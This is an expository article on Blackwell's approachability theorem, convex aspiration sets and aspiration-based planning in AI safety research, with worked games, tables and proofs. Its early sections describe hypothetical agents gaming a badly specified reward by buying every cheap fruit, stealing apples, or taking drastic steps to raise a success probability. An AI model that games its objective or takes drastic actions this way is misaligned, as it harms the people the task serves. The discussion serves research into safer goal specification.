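# Blackwell approachability and convex aspiration sets over several metrics

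## Goals stated as a region instead of a score

David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem is a result in game theory about a player who faces the same opponent repeatedly and receives several numbers each round instead of one. It gives the conditions under which the player can bring the running average of those numbers into a chosen region, whatever the opponent does. Aspiration-based planning, a much newer idea from AI safety research, also sets a region as the goal, but the planner has only one run in which to reach it.

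A shopping errand shows what such a goal looks like. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of an agent that must buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most EUR 1 apiece. Write o for the number of oranges, a for the number of apples and c for the total cost in euros. The acceptable outcomes form the set

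{(o, a, c) : o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ o + a}.

Buying six oranges and four apples for EUR 9 gives the point (6, 4, 9), which lies in the set. The same basket for EUR 11 lies outside it, as do eleven apples at ten cents each. All points in the set rank equally, so an agent that pays EUR 10 has done the errand as fully as one that pays EUR 6.

Dima and colleagues call such a set an aspiration set. Its coordinates are evaluation metrics, which are quantities that matter to the task but aren't necessarily better when larger. For example, more oranges are better up to ten, but going over ten is a failure. Their definition requires a bounded set, and the fruit set as written has no lower bound on cost. Adding c ≥ 0 makes it a rectangle.

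### The terms

The fruit set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, the point halfway between (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 6) is (5, 5, 8), which is also an acceptable basket. The instruction "all oranges or all apples, but no mixing" would not give a convex set. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all points with c ≤ 10. Every closed convex set is the overlap of some collection of halfspaces, so questions about a complicated region often reduce to questions about one flat boundary at a time.

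A vector payoff is a list of numbers, one for each criterion, received at one step. For example, buying an orange for 80 cents yields (1, 0, 0.8). In a repeated game, such as a thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors, two players choose actions over and over, and each pair of choices determines that round's payoff. A mixed action is a probability distribution over actions, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each.

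*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a closed convex set as approachable if the player has a strategy under which the distance between the average payoff and the set shrinks to zero with probability one, regardless of the opponent's strategy. This set is called the target set. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) explains why the definition uses the average. When the payoff is a single number, the minimax theorem determines which thresholds a player can guarantee in one round. With two or more numbers, simple counterexamples rule out any such one-round guarantee, so the guarantee concerns only the long-run average.

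The planner has no opponent. It acts in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in them, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. At a market, the state might be the agent's current stall and the contents of its basket, and asking for two apples might fail one time in ten because the stall has sold out. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "buy apples here if they cost less than 90 cents, otherwise walk on", and it may use randomness and memory. An episode is one run from the start to a final state, and the Total is the sum of the metric vector over that episode.

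The expected Total is the probability-weighted average of the Total over all possible outcomes. A policy that brings home eight apples half the time and twelve the other half has an expected Total of ten apples. Dima and colleagues count an aspiration as fulfilled when the expected Total lies in the aspiration set, so this policy can fulfill an aspiration for ten apples if its expected cost also fits, even though it never brings home exactly ten. The feasible set contains every expected Total that at least one policy can produce. If the aspiration set does not overlap the feasible set, no policy can fulfill the aspiration.

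### The case against a single reward, and for it

Designers usually give such an agent a goal by defining a reward, one number per step, whose expected sum the agent maximizes. For the errand, the reward might be o + a − c, fruit minus cost. An agent that maximizes this well will buy every piece of fruit in town that sells for less than a euro. The designer can add a cap, but it may leave other loopholes. Dima and colleagues cite this failure, in which a policy scores highly in an unintended and often extreme way, as a main reason for dropping maximization.

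A badly specified goal can still do harm when it is stated as a region. Stealing ten apples gives the point (0, 10, 0), which lies in the fruit set. But a region removes the constant push toward the extreme of whatever the designer measured. That leaves slack, which Dima and colleagues want to use to choose cautiously among the adequate options. The amount of slack depends on the size of the region. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a learner that looks for any option above a given level of reward. They point out that if this level lies between the best option and the runner-up, looking for a good enough option is the same task as looking for the best one.

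The other complaint about reward is that trade-offs are hard to reduce to a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and ask how anyone would weight them against each other. In practice, designers tend to set the weights by fiat. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a recent system that predicts four attributes of a language model's answer (politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety) and adds them with equal weights. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that in any such sum a gain in helpfulness can offset a breach of safety or privacy, a trade the designer may have meant to forbid.

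Defenders of scalar reward can appeal to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximizing an expected sum of scalar rewards. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further and argue that intelligence itself serves reward maximization. They also write that a scalar can already encode weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and aversion to risk, a claim that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes. One reading of the reward hypothesis has a trivial proof. If the goal is a particular deterministic policy that uses no memory, it is enough to give a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for each that does not, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes. But whoever writes that reward must already know what to do in every state, which is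 the hard part of the problem.

Bowling and colleagues model a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a reward computed from the latest step can represent this preference if and only if it obeys five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility: completeness (any two distributions are comparable), transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth governs how preferences carry over when the same step precedes two different histories.

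Constraints on expectations can violate independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Suppose a shopper wants as much fruit as possible at an expected cost of at most EUR 10. Plan A buys 10 pieces for EUR 10. Plan B buys 14 pieces for EUR 12, which breaks the budget, so the shopper prefers A. Plan C is to stay at home. A coin flip between A and C yields 5 pieces for EUR 5 in expectation, while one between B and C yields 7 pieces for EUR 6. Both are within budget and the second yields more fruit, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues build a similar reversal in a small MDP and conclude that constrained goals need not count as goals in their sense.

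A weighted sum of rewards cannot always single out the policy a designer wants. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states. In the left state the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 under a reward r₀ and −1 under another reward r₁. In the right state it earns +1 under both. Only the first step counts, and the agent must maximize expected r₀ while keeping expected r₁ at zero or above. It starts in the left state with probability 2/3 and in the right state otherwise. If it always moves from the left state, expected r₁ is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, which violates the constraint. If it never moves, expected r₀ is only 1/3. Moving half the time brings expected r₁ to exactly zero and expected r₀ to 2/3, the best the constraint permits. Suppose the designer instead combines the two rewards into r₀ + λr₁. In the left state, moving then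 earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy ties, including those that violate the constraint, so no value of λ singles out the policy of moving half the time.

In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a related conclusion for a wider class of goals, those that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. They conclude that a fixed reward cannot express these goals. The restriction to a fixed reward matters because Blackwell's player also works with one number at a time but keeps changing which number it uses.

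Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, concede that having several objectives does not by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number. Their objection concerns the form a drive takes. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an organism has to keep them within bounds and gains nothing by pushing them as high as they will go. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a scalar leaves no room for values that a person cannot compare at all, which is an objection to the completeness axiom rather than the independence axiom.

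A defender of reward can answer that the eight-or-twelve shopper shows what is wrong with constraints on expectations. Someone who wants ten apples wants ten in the basket, not just ten on average. A reward of 1 for any basket in the fruit set and 0 for any other captures this goal. As long as the state records what is in the basket, this is a valid scalar reward, and it satisfies independence. This answer seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. The reward framework can express a region of acceptable outcomes, but not, in general, a region of acceptable expected values. However, the 0-or-1 reward makes the agent a maximizer again, with a reason to take drastic steps if they raise its chance of success from 99 percent to 99.9. Aspiration planners avoid that pressure by requiring only that the expected values be acceptable.

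### Aspiration levels and target sets

The idea of a satisfactory region is older than Blackwell's theorem. In the memorandum *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), the economist Herbert Simon considers a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as very satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this threshold the aspiration level. When several things matter, such as a job's salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, Simon replaces the single payoff with a vector and sets a threshold for each component. The person then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all meet every threshold. For a single payoff, the memorandum also lists weaker rules, which require only that the expected payoff reach the threshold or that the probability of falling short stay small. An aspiration planner extends the expected-value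 rule to several metrics and to convex regions of any shape.

In the 1955 journal version, Simon complained that classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". He also answered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both were satisfactory. He replied partly that offers often arrive one at a time, in which case the seller never faces that choice. More fundamentally, he argued that people generally don't have weights for comparing the components or know what it would cost to search for something better. This argument supports the use of regions by agents with limited knowledge, but it doesn't justify ignoring a better outcome that is clearly available.

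Simon's idea and Blackwell's theorem came together in machine learning in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Mannor and Shimkin specify a learning agent's goal as a target set for its long-run average reward vector, and they use Blackwell's work to find conditions under which the agent can reach it. They motivate target sets with engineering examples. A temperature regulator may have to stay within one degree of a set point, which makes the target an interval. A network operator may promise a minimum data rate and a maximum share of lost data, which makes it a rectangle with one open side. In a greenhouse, the permitted humidity depends on the temperature, so the region has a less regular shape. They mention in passing that Simon's decision makers also accept alternatives that meet aspiration levels fixed beforehand. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient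 for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) extends approachability-based learning to much more general state spaces.

In one of Mannor and Shimkin's examples, a room has a heater that always overshoots the desired temperature range and a cooler that always undershoots it. A controller can bring the average temperature into the range by switching to the cooler when the average so far is too high and to the heater when it is too low, but the room itself is always too hot or too cold. Blackwell's theorem gives this kind of guarantee about a long-run average, and it holds against an opponent who may do anything. The planner of Dima and colleagues instead guarantees that the expected Total of a single episode will lie exactly in the set. It faces no opponent and knows the probabilities, but it has no later rounds in which to make up for a bad start. Both methods steer a vector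 into a convex region, but how much does the theorem about long-run averages support the guarantee about a single episode, and how much does either support the claim that an agent with such a goal is safer?

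## Blackwell's theorem and the steering strategy

In matching pennies, a player and an opponent each put down a coin. The player wins EUR 1 if both coins show the same side and loses EUR 1 if they differ. A player who knows that the opponent favours heads can win on average by always putting down heads. If the opponent mixes heads and tails evenly, the player's expected win is EUR 0, even if the player knows this. So a player who knows the opponent's habits can guarantee an expected win of EUR 0 but no more. A player who knows nothing can guarantee the same by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

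John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this observation to every two-player game with finitely many actions in which one side wins what the other loses. Write p for the player's mixed action, q for the opponent's, and p·Mq for the player's expected winnings. Then

max over p of (min over q of p·Mq) = min over q of (max over p of p·Mq).

The player commits first on the left side, and the opponent commits first on the right. Since the two sides are equal, committing first does not put the player at a disadvantage. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) starts from this theorem and introduces approachability as its generalization to vector payoffs. Blackwell (1956) gave that generalization in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, but it required a weaker notion of success.

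### A target that no single move can hit

Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give a small example of what goes wrong with vector payoffs. The player and the opponent each pick a number between 0 and 1, x and y respectively, and the payoff is the pair (x, y). The target set is the diagonal, where x = y. For example, two housemates might each put up to EUR 1 into a kitty every week, and one of them, the player, wants the two contributions to match.

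A player who knew y in advance could hit the diagonal by choosing x = y. Without that knowledge, any fixed x hits it for only one value of y. Abernethy and colleagues call a target set response-satisfiable if the player, knowing the opponent's strategy in advance, always has a reply that puts the payoff in the set. They call it satisfiable ("forceable" in lecture notes from Columbia University) if a single strategy of the player does this against every strategy of the opponent. The diagonal is response-satisfiable but not satisfiable. For a goal such as "win at least EUR 0", the two properties are equivalent by the minimax theorem.

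The difficulty is satisfying two conditions at once. A player can guarantee x ≤ y by paying 0, or x ≥ y by paying 1. Each condition is a threshold on the single number x − y, so the minimax theorem covers it. The diagonal x = y requires both conditions, but only a payment of 0 guarantees the first and only a payment of 1 guarantees the second.

An aspiration planner doesn't have this problem because it has no opponent. It has only one situation to reply to, so advance knowledge wouldn't let it reach any additional sets.

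Blackwell's solution was to repeat the game and judge only the long-run average, as the definition of approachability does. In the diagonal game, the player can bring that average to the target against any opponent by paying whatever the housemate paid last week. The player's payments are then the housemate's shifted by one week, so the two totals differ only by the player's first payment and the housemate's latest one. After T weeks, the averages differ by at most 1/T.

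Copying works here because a payment from one week can offset a payment from another. But in matching pennies, a player who copies the opponent's last coin loses every round after the first if the opponent alternates heads and tails, even though an average payoff of at least EUR 0 is approachable.

The player also has to learn something about the opponent's choices. Melvin Katz wrote a doctoral thesis on this issue under Blackwell and published part of it in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*. In Katz's model, a referee sends the player a signal after each round. If the signals carry no information about the opponent's choices, the player can approach a closed set only if one fixed mixed action keeps the expected payoff in it, whatever the opponent does. In other words, the set has to be satisfiable, and repetition alone doesn't help. A housemate who learns nothing about the other's choices therefore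 cannot approach the diagonal.

In Katz's model, the referee draws the signal at random, with probabilities that depend on the pair of actions. If these probability distributions are linearly independent, the player can still approach the same convex sets as under full information, even though the signal is noisy.

### Two conditions for approachability

Blackwell's theorem gives an exact test for closed convex sets, and it comes in two forms. The form that leads to a strategy uses halfspaces. Take any direction u, which is a list of weights, one for each criterion. Write ⟨u, z⟩ for the weighted sum u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + …, and σ(u) for the largest value of this sum over the target set S. The halfspace

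H(u) = {z : ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ σ(u)}

then contains S and touches it. The condition is that for every direction u in which S is bounded, the player has an action that keeps the payoff in H(u) against every action of the opponent. The set S is approachable if and only if this holds.

Each halfspace turns the vector game into a game about one number, the weighted sum. A designer can therefore check a halfspace by computing the value of a zero-sum game, or equivalently by solving a linear program, as *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries* (2023) points out. In the diagonal game, the diagonal runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so σ(u) is the larger of 0 and u₁ + u₂. If u₁ is positive, the player pays 0. The weighted sum is then u₂y, which is at most 0 when u₂ is negative and at most u₂ otherwise, so it never exceeds σ(u). If u₁ is negative, a similar calculation shows that paying 1 works. If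 u₁ is zero, any payment works. The diagonal therefore passes the check for every halfspace, although the player needs different payments for different halfspaces.

In the second form, a closed convex set is approachable if and only if it is response-satisfiable, meaning that every mixed action of the opponent has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. Abernethy and colleagues prefer this version because it looks more like the minimax theorem, though they note that people usually attribute the halfspace version to Blackwell. Both versions go back to Blackwell's 1956 article. Katz states the reply version geometrically and refers to that article for the proof. If T(q) is the set of expected payoffs that the player can obtain against the opponent's mixed action q, then a closed convex set is approachable exactly when it meets every T(q). In the diagonal game, T(y) is the horizontal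 line segment at height y, which crosses the diagonal at (y, y).

The scalar minimax theorem connects the two forms. Write f(x, y) for the payoff vector, and suppose that for every y the player has a reply x that puts f(x, y) in S. Take any halfspace that contains S, defined by ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ c, and consider the scalar game in which the player tries to keep ⟨u, f(x, y)⟩ at or below c. If the opponent reveals y first, the player can succeed by replying with a payoff in S. By the minimax theorem, the player can also succeed by committing first to some action, and that action enforces the halfspace. In the diagonal game with u = (1, −1), for example, the scalar payoff is x − y. A player who sees y first can hold it to 0 by choosing x = y, and a player who commits first can hold it to at most 0 by choosing x = 0.

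For the converse, Abernethy and colleagues suppose that the player has no reply to some strategy y₀ of the opponent that puts the payoff in S. The payoffs available to the player against y₀ form a closed, bounded and convex set that does not meet S, so a hyperplane separates the two sets. Every action of the player against y₀ gives a payoff outside the halfspace that contains S, so the player cannot enforce this halfspace. The opponent can also play y₀ in every round, which keeps the average payoff at least a fixed distance from S.

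This argument requires convex sets of choices and a payoff that is linear, up to a constant, in each side's choice. In matching pennies without lotteries, each coin the opponent might play has a winning reply, but neither reply wins against both coins, so the minimax step fails. Allowing lotteries fixes this. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* describes the same problem in an online optimization setting where payoffs depend on decisions in complicated ways. Lotteries would fix it there too, but an algorithm would then have to optimize over probability distributions on a continuous space, which is generally intractable. In such settings, having a reply to every move doesn't guarantee that a practical method can approach the target.

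Even when the response condition holds, the player cannot simply apply it, because they must act without seeing the opponent's next move. Replying to the opponent's average so far can fail. In the diagonal game, this means paying the housemate's average past contribution. If the housemate pays nothing for 500 weeks and then EUR 1 a week for the next 500, the housemate's average is 50 cents but the player's is only about 15, because the player's payments lag behind. An opponent who keeps switching, after longer and longer stretches, can reopen the gap forever. Principato and Stoltz (2025) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* that replying to forecasts does work if the forecasts are calibrated, which roughly means that the opponent's actual play matches them on average. The halfspace condition gives a more direct method that needs no forecasts.

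### Steering by the nearest point

Blackwell's strategy repeats four steps in every round:

1. Compute the average payoff so far.
2. Project it onto the target set, which means finding the nearest point of the set. If the average already lies in the set, play anything.
3. Take the vector from that nearest point to the average as the steering direction u.
4. Play an action that enforces the halfspace H(u).

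The boundary of H(u) passes through the nearest point and is perpendicular to u. The target set lies on one side and the current average on the other, and the player ensures that the next payoff falls on the target's side. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* formulates this last step as a halfspace oracle, a subroutine that takes a direction and returns a suitable action. Only the direction of u matters, so *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) rescales u to a unit vector.

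Suppose that in the diagonal game the player begins with x = 0.5 and the housemate pays 0.2. The average so far is (0.5, 0.2). The nearest point of the diagonal is (0.35, 0.35), so the steering direction is (0.15, −0.15), and the halfspace consists of all points with x ≤ y. Only a payment of 0 guarantees x ≤ y for every possible y, so the player pays nothing in the second week. If the housemate then pays 0.7, the average moves to (0.25, 0.45), on the other side of the diagonal. Now the player has to guarantee x ≥ y, and only a payment of 1 does so. The table shows six rounds of the game.

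| Round | Player pays x | Housemate pays y | Average payoff so far | Nearest point of the diagonal | Distance | Player's next payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | (0.500, 0.200) | (0.350, 0.350) | 0.212 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | (0.250, 0.450) | (0.350, 0.350) | 0.141 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | (0.500, 0.433) | (0.467, 0.467) | 0.047 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | (0.375, 0.550) | (0.463, 0.463) | 0.124 | 1 |
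| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | (0.500, 0.560) | (0.530, 0.530) | 0.042 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | (0.583, 0.600) | (0.592, 0.592) | 0.012 | 1 |

After the first round, the player pays only 0 or 1. Moderate payments would bring individual weeks closer to the diagonal, but none guarantees a payoff in either halfspace. For example, a player who needs x ≤ y and pays 0.5 fails if the housemate pays 0.2. As a result, the average payoff ends up within 0.012 of the diagonal, although no single payoff in the table lies on it and the two contributions in a week differ by 0.52 on average.

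The distance to the diagonal more than doubles in round 4, because the housemate's payment of 0.9 carries the average well past the diagonal. But the difference between the two housemates' total payments stays small. Whenever the player has paid more in total, the player pays 0, so the difference cannot grow, and it falls by at most 1. The reverse happens whenever the player has paid less. The totals therefore never differ by more than EUR 1, and after T rounds the distance to the diagonal is at most 1/(√2·T). Copying last week's payment achieves the same bound with less extreme payments. On the sequence in the table, the two contributions in a single week would differ by 0.35 on average instead of 0.52. The advantage of the steering strategy is that it works in every game that passes the halfspace test.

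The strategy is simpler when the target is a single threshold. If the payoff is a single number and the player wants an average of at most λ, the steering direction is always the same, so the player can keep repeating the same minimax action. The Columbia notes therefore need only the minimax theorem to show that the player can approach the threshold if λ is at least the value of the game. In several dimensions, the nearest point moves along the boundary of the target, and the weights in u change with it. For example, if the average is too high only on cost, all the weight falls on cost. If it is also late, u weights cost and lateness in proportion to how far each exceeds its limit.

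When the target sets separate upper and lower limits on each criterion, the projection is easy to compute, because the player only has to replace each coordinate outside its limits with the nearer limit. For a general convex set the projection can be hard to compute, and Principato and Stoltz warn that this often makes the strategy impossible to run efficiently. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* describes variants that measure distance differently and others that use replies instead of projection. Regret minimization provides another way to choose the direction.

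### Why the distance shrinks

The proof of convergence tracks the squared distance between the average payoff and the target set S from one round to the next. Let fₜ be the payoff in round t, f̄ₜ the average of the first t payoffs, πₜ the point of S nearest to f̄ₜ, and dₜ the distance between f̄ₜ and πₜ. Assume that S and all payoffs lie inside a ball of radius L, so any two of these points are at most 2L apart.

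The distance from f̄_T to S is at most its distance to any particular point of S, including the previous nearest point π_{T−1}. So

d_T² ≤ |f̄_T − π_{T−1}|².

The new average is a mixture of the old average, with weight (T−1)/T, and the new payoff, with weight 1/T. Substituting this and expanding the square gives

d_T² ≤ ((T−1)/T)² · d_{T−1}² + (1/T²) · |f_T − π_{T−1}|² + (2(T−1)/T²) · ⟨f̄_{T−1} − π_{T−1}, f_T − π_{T−1}⟩.

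In the last term, the vector f̄_{T−1} − π_{T−1} is the steering direction u, and the player's action guarantees ⟨u, f_T⟩ ≤ σ(u). Since π_{T−1} is the point of S nearest the old average, no point of S lies farther along u, so σ(u) = ⟨u, π_{T−1}⟩. The last term is therefore zero or negative, and the inequality still holds without it. If the old average was already in S, then u is zero and so is the term.

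In the middle term, f_T and π_{T−1} both lie in the ball, so their squared distance is at most 4L². Multiplying through by T² leaves

T² · d_T² ≤ (T−1)² · d_{T−1}² + 4L².

The quantity T²·d_T² therefore grows by at most 4L² in each round, starting from zero. After T rounds it is at most 4L²·T, which gives

d_T ≤ 2L/√T.

In the worst case, the new payoff lies on the flat boundary, so the step from the nearest point to the payoff is perpendicular to the current error. By Pythagoras, perpendicular steps add their squares instead of their lengths. The accumulated error T·d_T therefore grows like √T, and the average error d_T shrinks to zero like 1/√T. If the new payoff could point in the same direction as the error every time, the accumulated error would grow like T and the average error would not shrink.

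The target set need not lie in a ball, so it can be unbounded, like "at most EUR 10, any amount of fruit". *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* obtains the same bound when only the payoffs lie in a ball of radius L, by comparing the new payoff with the old average instead of the nearest point. The paper also allows for errors in the halfspace oracle. If the player picks an unsuitable action in m of the T rounds, the bound grows by a factor of at most √(1 + 2m). Four mistakes thus at most triple the bound, and the distance still goes to zero.

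The number of criteria affects the bound through L. With a single criterion that ranges from −1 to 1, the ball has radius 1, and the bound falls to 0.1 after 400 rounds. With four such criteria, the radius is 2, and the bound takes 1,600 rounds to reach 0.1. After one round the bound is 2L, the diameter of the ball, so it gives no information about a single play.

For many games the bound is pessimistic. In the diagonal game, a ball centered at (0.5, 0.5) has radius 0.707, and the bound after six rounds is 0.577, about fifty times the distance in the table. The accumulated difference in this game stays below a constant instead of growing like √T. But no strategy can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, because some online learning problems can be restated as games with two-dimensional payoffs where a faster rate is impossible. Principato and Stoltz add that Blackwell's strategy need not achieve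 the best possible rate in particular games.

### When the actions are random

Blackwell's original game has finitely many actions. *Blackwell Prediction for Categorical Data* (2011) restates it as a table in which the player picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and the cell where they meet contains the payoff vector. The strategies x and y become mixed actions p and q, and the payoff f(p, q) becomes an expected payoff. The diagonal game also has a finite version, in which each housemate pays either nothing or EUR 1, and x and y are the probabilities of paying.

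Both conditions of the theorem now concern expected payoffs. In step 4, the player chooses the mixed action p that minimizes the maximum of ⟨u, f(p, q)⟩ over all q, then draws an action from p. The expected payoff lies in the halfspace, but the actual payoff may fall outside it. In matching pennies with a target of at least EUR 0, a player who chooses sides at random loses ten rounds in a row about once in a thousand attempts. No strategy can rule out such a streak, so the guarantee now holds with probability one rather than for every possible outcome.

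The opponent must also choose without seeing the result of the current draw. In matching pennies, an opponent who saw the player's coin first would win every time. The opponent may know the player's probabilities, because the player's action protects against every q. When the player's choice involves no draw, as in the numerical diagonal game, the opponent can safely move second, as in *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries*.

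Most of the proof survives. The last term in the recursion can now be positive in some rounds, but its expected value, given everything that has happened so far, is still zero or negative. Taking expectations throughout gives

expected value of d_T² ≤ 4L²/T.

For payoffs in a ball of radius 1, the root-mean-square distance after 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 0.02. This alone does not prove convergence with probability one, because the average might still make rare excursions away from the target, infinitely often. Principato and Stoltz close this gap with a standard argument. They add to dₜ² an allowance for all the noise still to come, which with the constants used here is

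wₜ = dₜ² + 4L² · (1/(t+1)² + 1/(t+2)² + …).

The expected next value of wₜ, given the past, is never larger than its current value, so wₜ is a nonnegative supermartingale and converges with probability one. Since the expected value of wₜ tends to zero, the limit must be zero, and dₜ also tends to zero.

If the player sees the opponent's actions, the randomness can be handled more neatly by the method in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*. This method records in each round the expected payoff of the player's mixed action against the opponent's actual action, and steers the average of these records. The player's draws no longer affect the steering, so the earlier proof applies without change and the bound 2L/√T holds with certainty for the recorded average. The actual average payoff differs from the recorded one only because the player's draws are random,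 and this difference vanishes in the long run by the law of large numbers. Katz uses the same method for a player who sees the opponent's past actions but not the player's own.

Repetition in these games lets a player average out randomness and correct for the opponent's earlier actions. A forecasting problem from Principato and Stoltz needs it only for the first purpose. In each round, a forecaster announces an interval for an unknown number in a known range, aiming to miss at most 10 percent of the time and to keep the intervals short. One strategy is to announce the whole range with probability 90 percent and an empty interval otherwise. Whatever numbers come up, it misses 10 percent of the time in expectation, and its average interval length is 90 percent of the range. Such intervals are useless as forecasts, but Principato and Stoltz prove that no strategy can guarantee a shorter average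 length at this miss rate against an unrestricted opponent. The target with these two limits is satisfiable, so the forecaster meets it in expectation in every round and needs many rounds only to average out the random draws. In the diagonal game, no mixed action meets the target in expectation against every opponent, so the player can only correct in later rounds for what the opponent did in earlier ones.

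## How approachability and online learning translate into each other

In online learning, someone makes repeated decisions and learns the loss from each only after making it. Suppose a shopper orders a kilogram of apples every week, split in any way between stalls A and B, before the stalls set their prices. The shopper orders the whole kilogram from the stall whose past prices add up to less, or half from each if the totals are equal.

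| Week | Price at A (EUR) | Price at B (EUR) | Share ordered from A | Shopper pays (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | | 9.50 |

Always ordering from A would have cost EUR 7, so the shopper's regret is EUR 2.50. Someone who knew all the prices in advance could have paid only EUR 5 by switching stalls, but regret is measured only against the best fixed decision.

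In the general problem, called online linear optimization, a learner picks a point wₜ from a bounded convex set K in each round, then sees a cost vector cₜ and pays ⟨cₜ, wₜ⟩. The regret after T rounds is

Regret = Σ ⟨cₜ, wₜ⟩ − min over w in K of Σ ⟨cₜ, w⟩.

Abernethy and colleagues call an algorithm no-regret if its regret grows no faster than √T on every sequence of costs, so its average regret per round goes to zero. The shopper's rule, known as follow the leader, fails this test. Suppose B starts out 50 cents cheaper, and from then on the stall with the lower total always charges EUR 2 while the other charges EUR 1. The shopper pays EUR 2 every week, but each stall's average price tends to EUR 1.50, so the regret grows by about 50 cents a week. Online gradient descent, which is no-regret, moves the last decision a small step in the direction that would have lowered the last cost, then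 returns to the nearest point of K.

In 1956, James Hannan gave the first no-regret algorithm for a finite set of actions, and Blackwell pointed out at about the same time that approachability leads to a similar guarantee. Many researchers considered approachability strictly more powerful than regret minimization, according to Abernethy and colleagues, who show how to convert any algorithm for either problem into one for the other.

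### A learner that picks the steering direction

The conversion is simplest when the target set is a convex cone, meaning that it contains all sums and nonnegative multiples of its points. Suppose a courier has daily limits on cost and delivery time, and records how much each day exceeds them. The courier wants both average overruns to be zero or less. The pairs that satisfy this form a cone C.

The useful steering directions are the vectors u with ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in C. They form a second cone, the polar cone. For the courier, it consists of all nonnegative weights on cost and time. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the distance from a point z to C is a maximum over these directions:

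dist(z, C) = max of ⟨u, z⟩ over all u in the polar cone with length at most 1.

For example, average overruns of (0.3, 0.4) lie at distance 0.5 from the target. The weights (0.6, 0.8) give a weighted sum of 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, the largest possible for weights of length 1.

A no-regret learner can therefore look for the worst direction while the game goes on. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner picks a direction uₜ of length at most 1 from the polar cone.
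2. The halfspace oracle returns an action that keeps ⟨uₜ, f⟩ at or below zero for every payoff f the opponent can cause.
3. The player takes this action and observes the payoff fₜ.
4. The learner receives −fₜ as its cost vector.

The learner's total cost is −Σ⟨uₜ, fₜ⟩, which is at least zero because of step 2. The best fixed direction in hindsight would have cost −max Σ⟨u, fₜ⟩, which by the distance formula is −T times the distance between the average payoff and C. Regret is the first quantity minus the second, so

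distance ≤ Regret / T.

The oracle stops the learner from gaining in the directions the learner picks. The learner gains almost as much as it would have with the best fixed direction, so it could not have gained much with that direction either. The average payoff is therefore close to the target.

With online gradient descent, the courier adds a small multiple of each day's overruns to the weights and sets negative weights to zero. If the weight vector becomes longer than 1, the courier shortens it to length 1. These weights can differ from those in Blackwell's strategy, which steers by the nearest point. Suppose the first day is EUR 1 under budget and the second is EUR 0.60 over. The average is EUR 0.20 under budget, so Blackwell's strategy puts no weight on cost. Under gradient descent, the cost weight starts at zero, stays there after the first day, and rises after the second. The courier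 therefore reacts to a recent overrun even though earlier savings cover it, and the average still approaches the target.

### Regret as a target set

The opposite conversion gives the shopper a vector payoff each week, whose two entries are what the shopper paid minus the price at A and what the shopper paid minus the price at B. Over the four weeks in the table, this vector averages (0.625, 0.125). The shopper has no long-run regret if both averages end up at zero or below, which is the same target as the courier's. A shopper who knew the week's prices could order from the cheaper stall, making both entries zero or less. The target is therefore response-satisfiable, and Blackwell's theorem provides a strategy that approaches it without knowing the week's prices.

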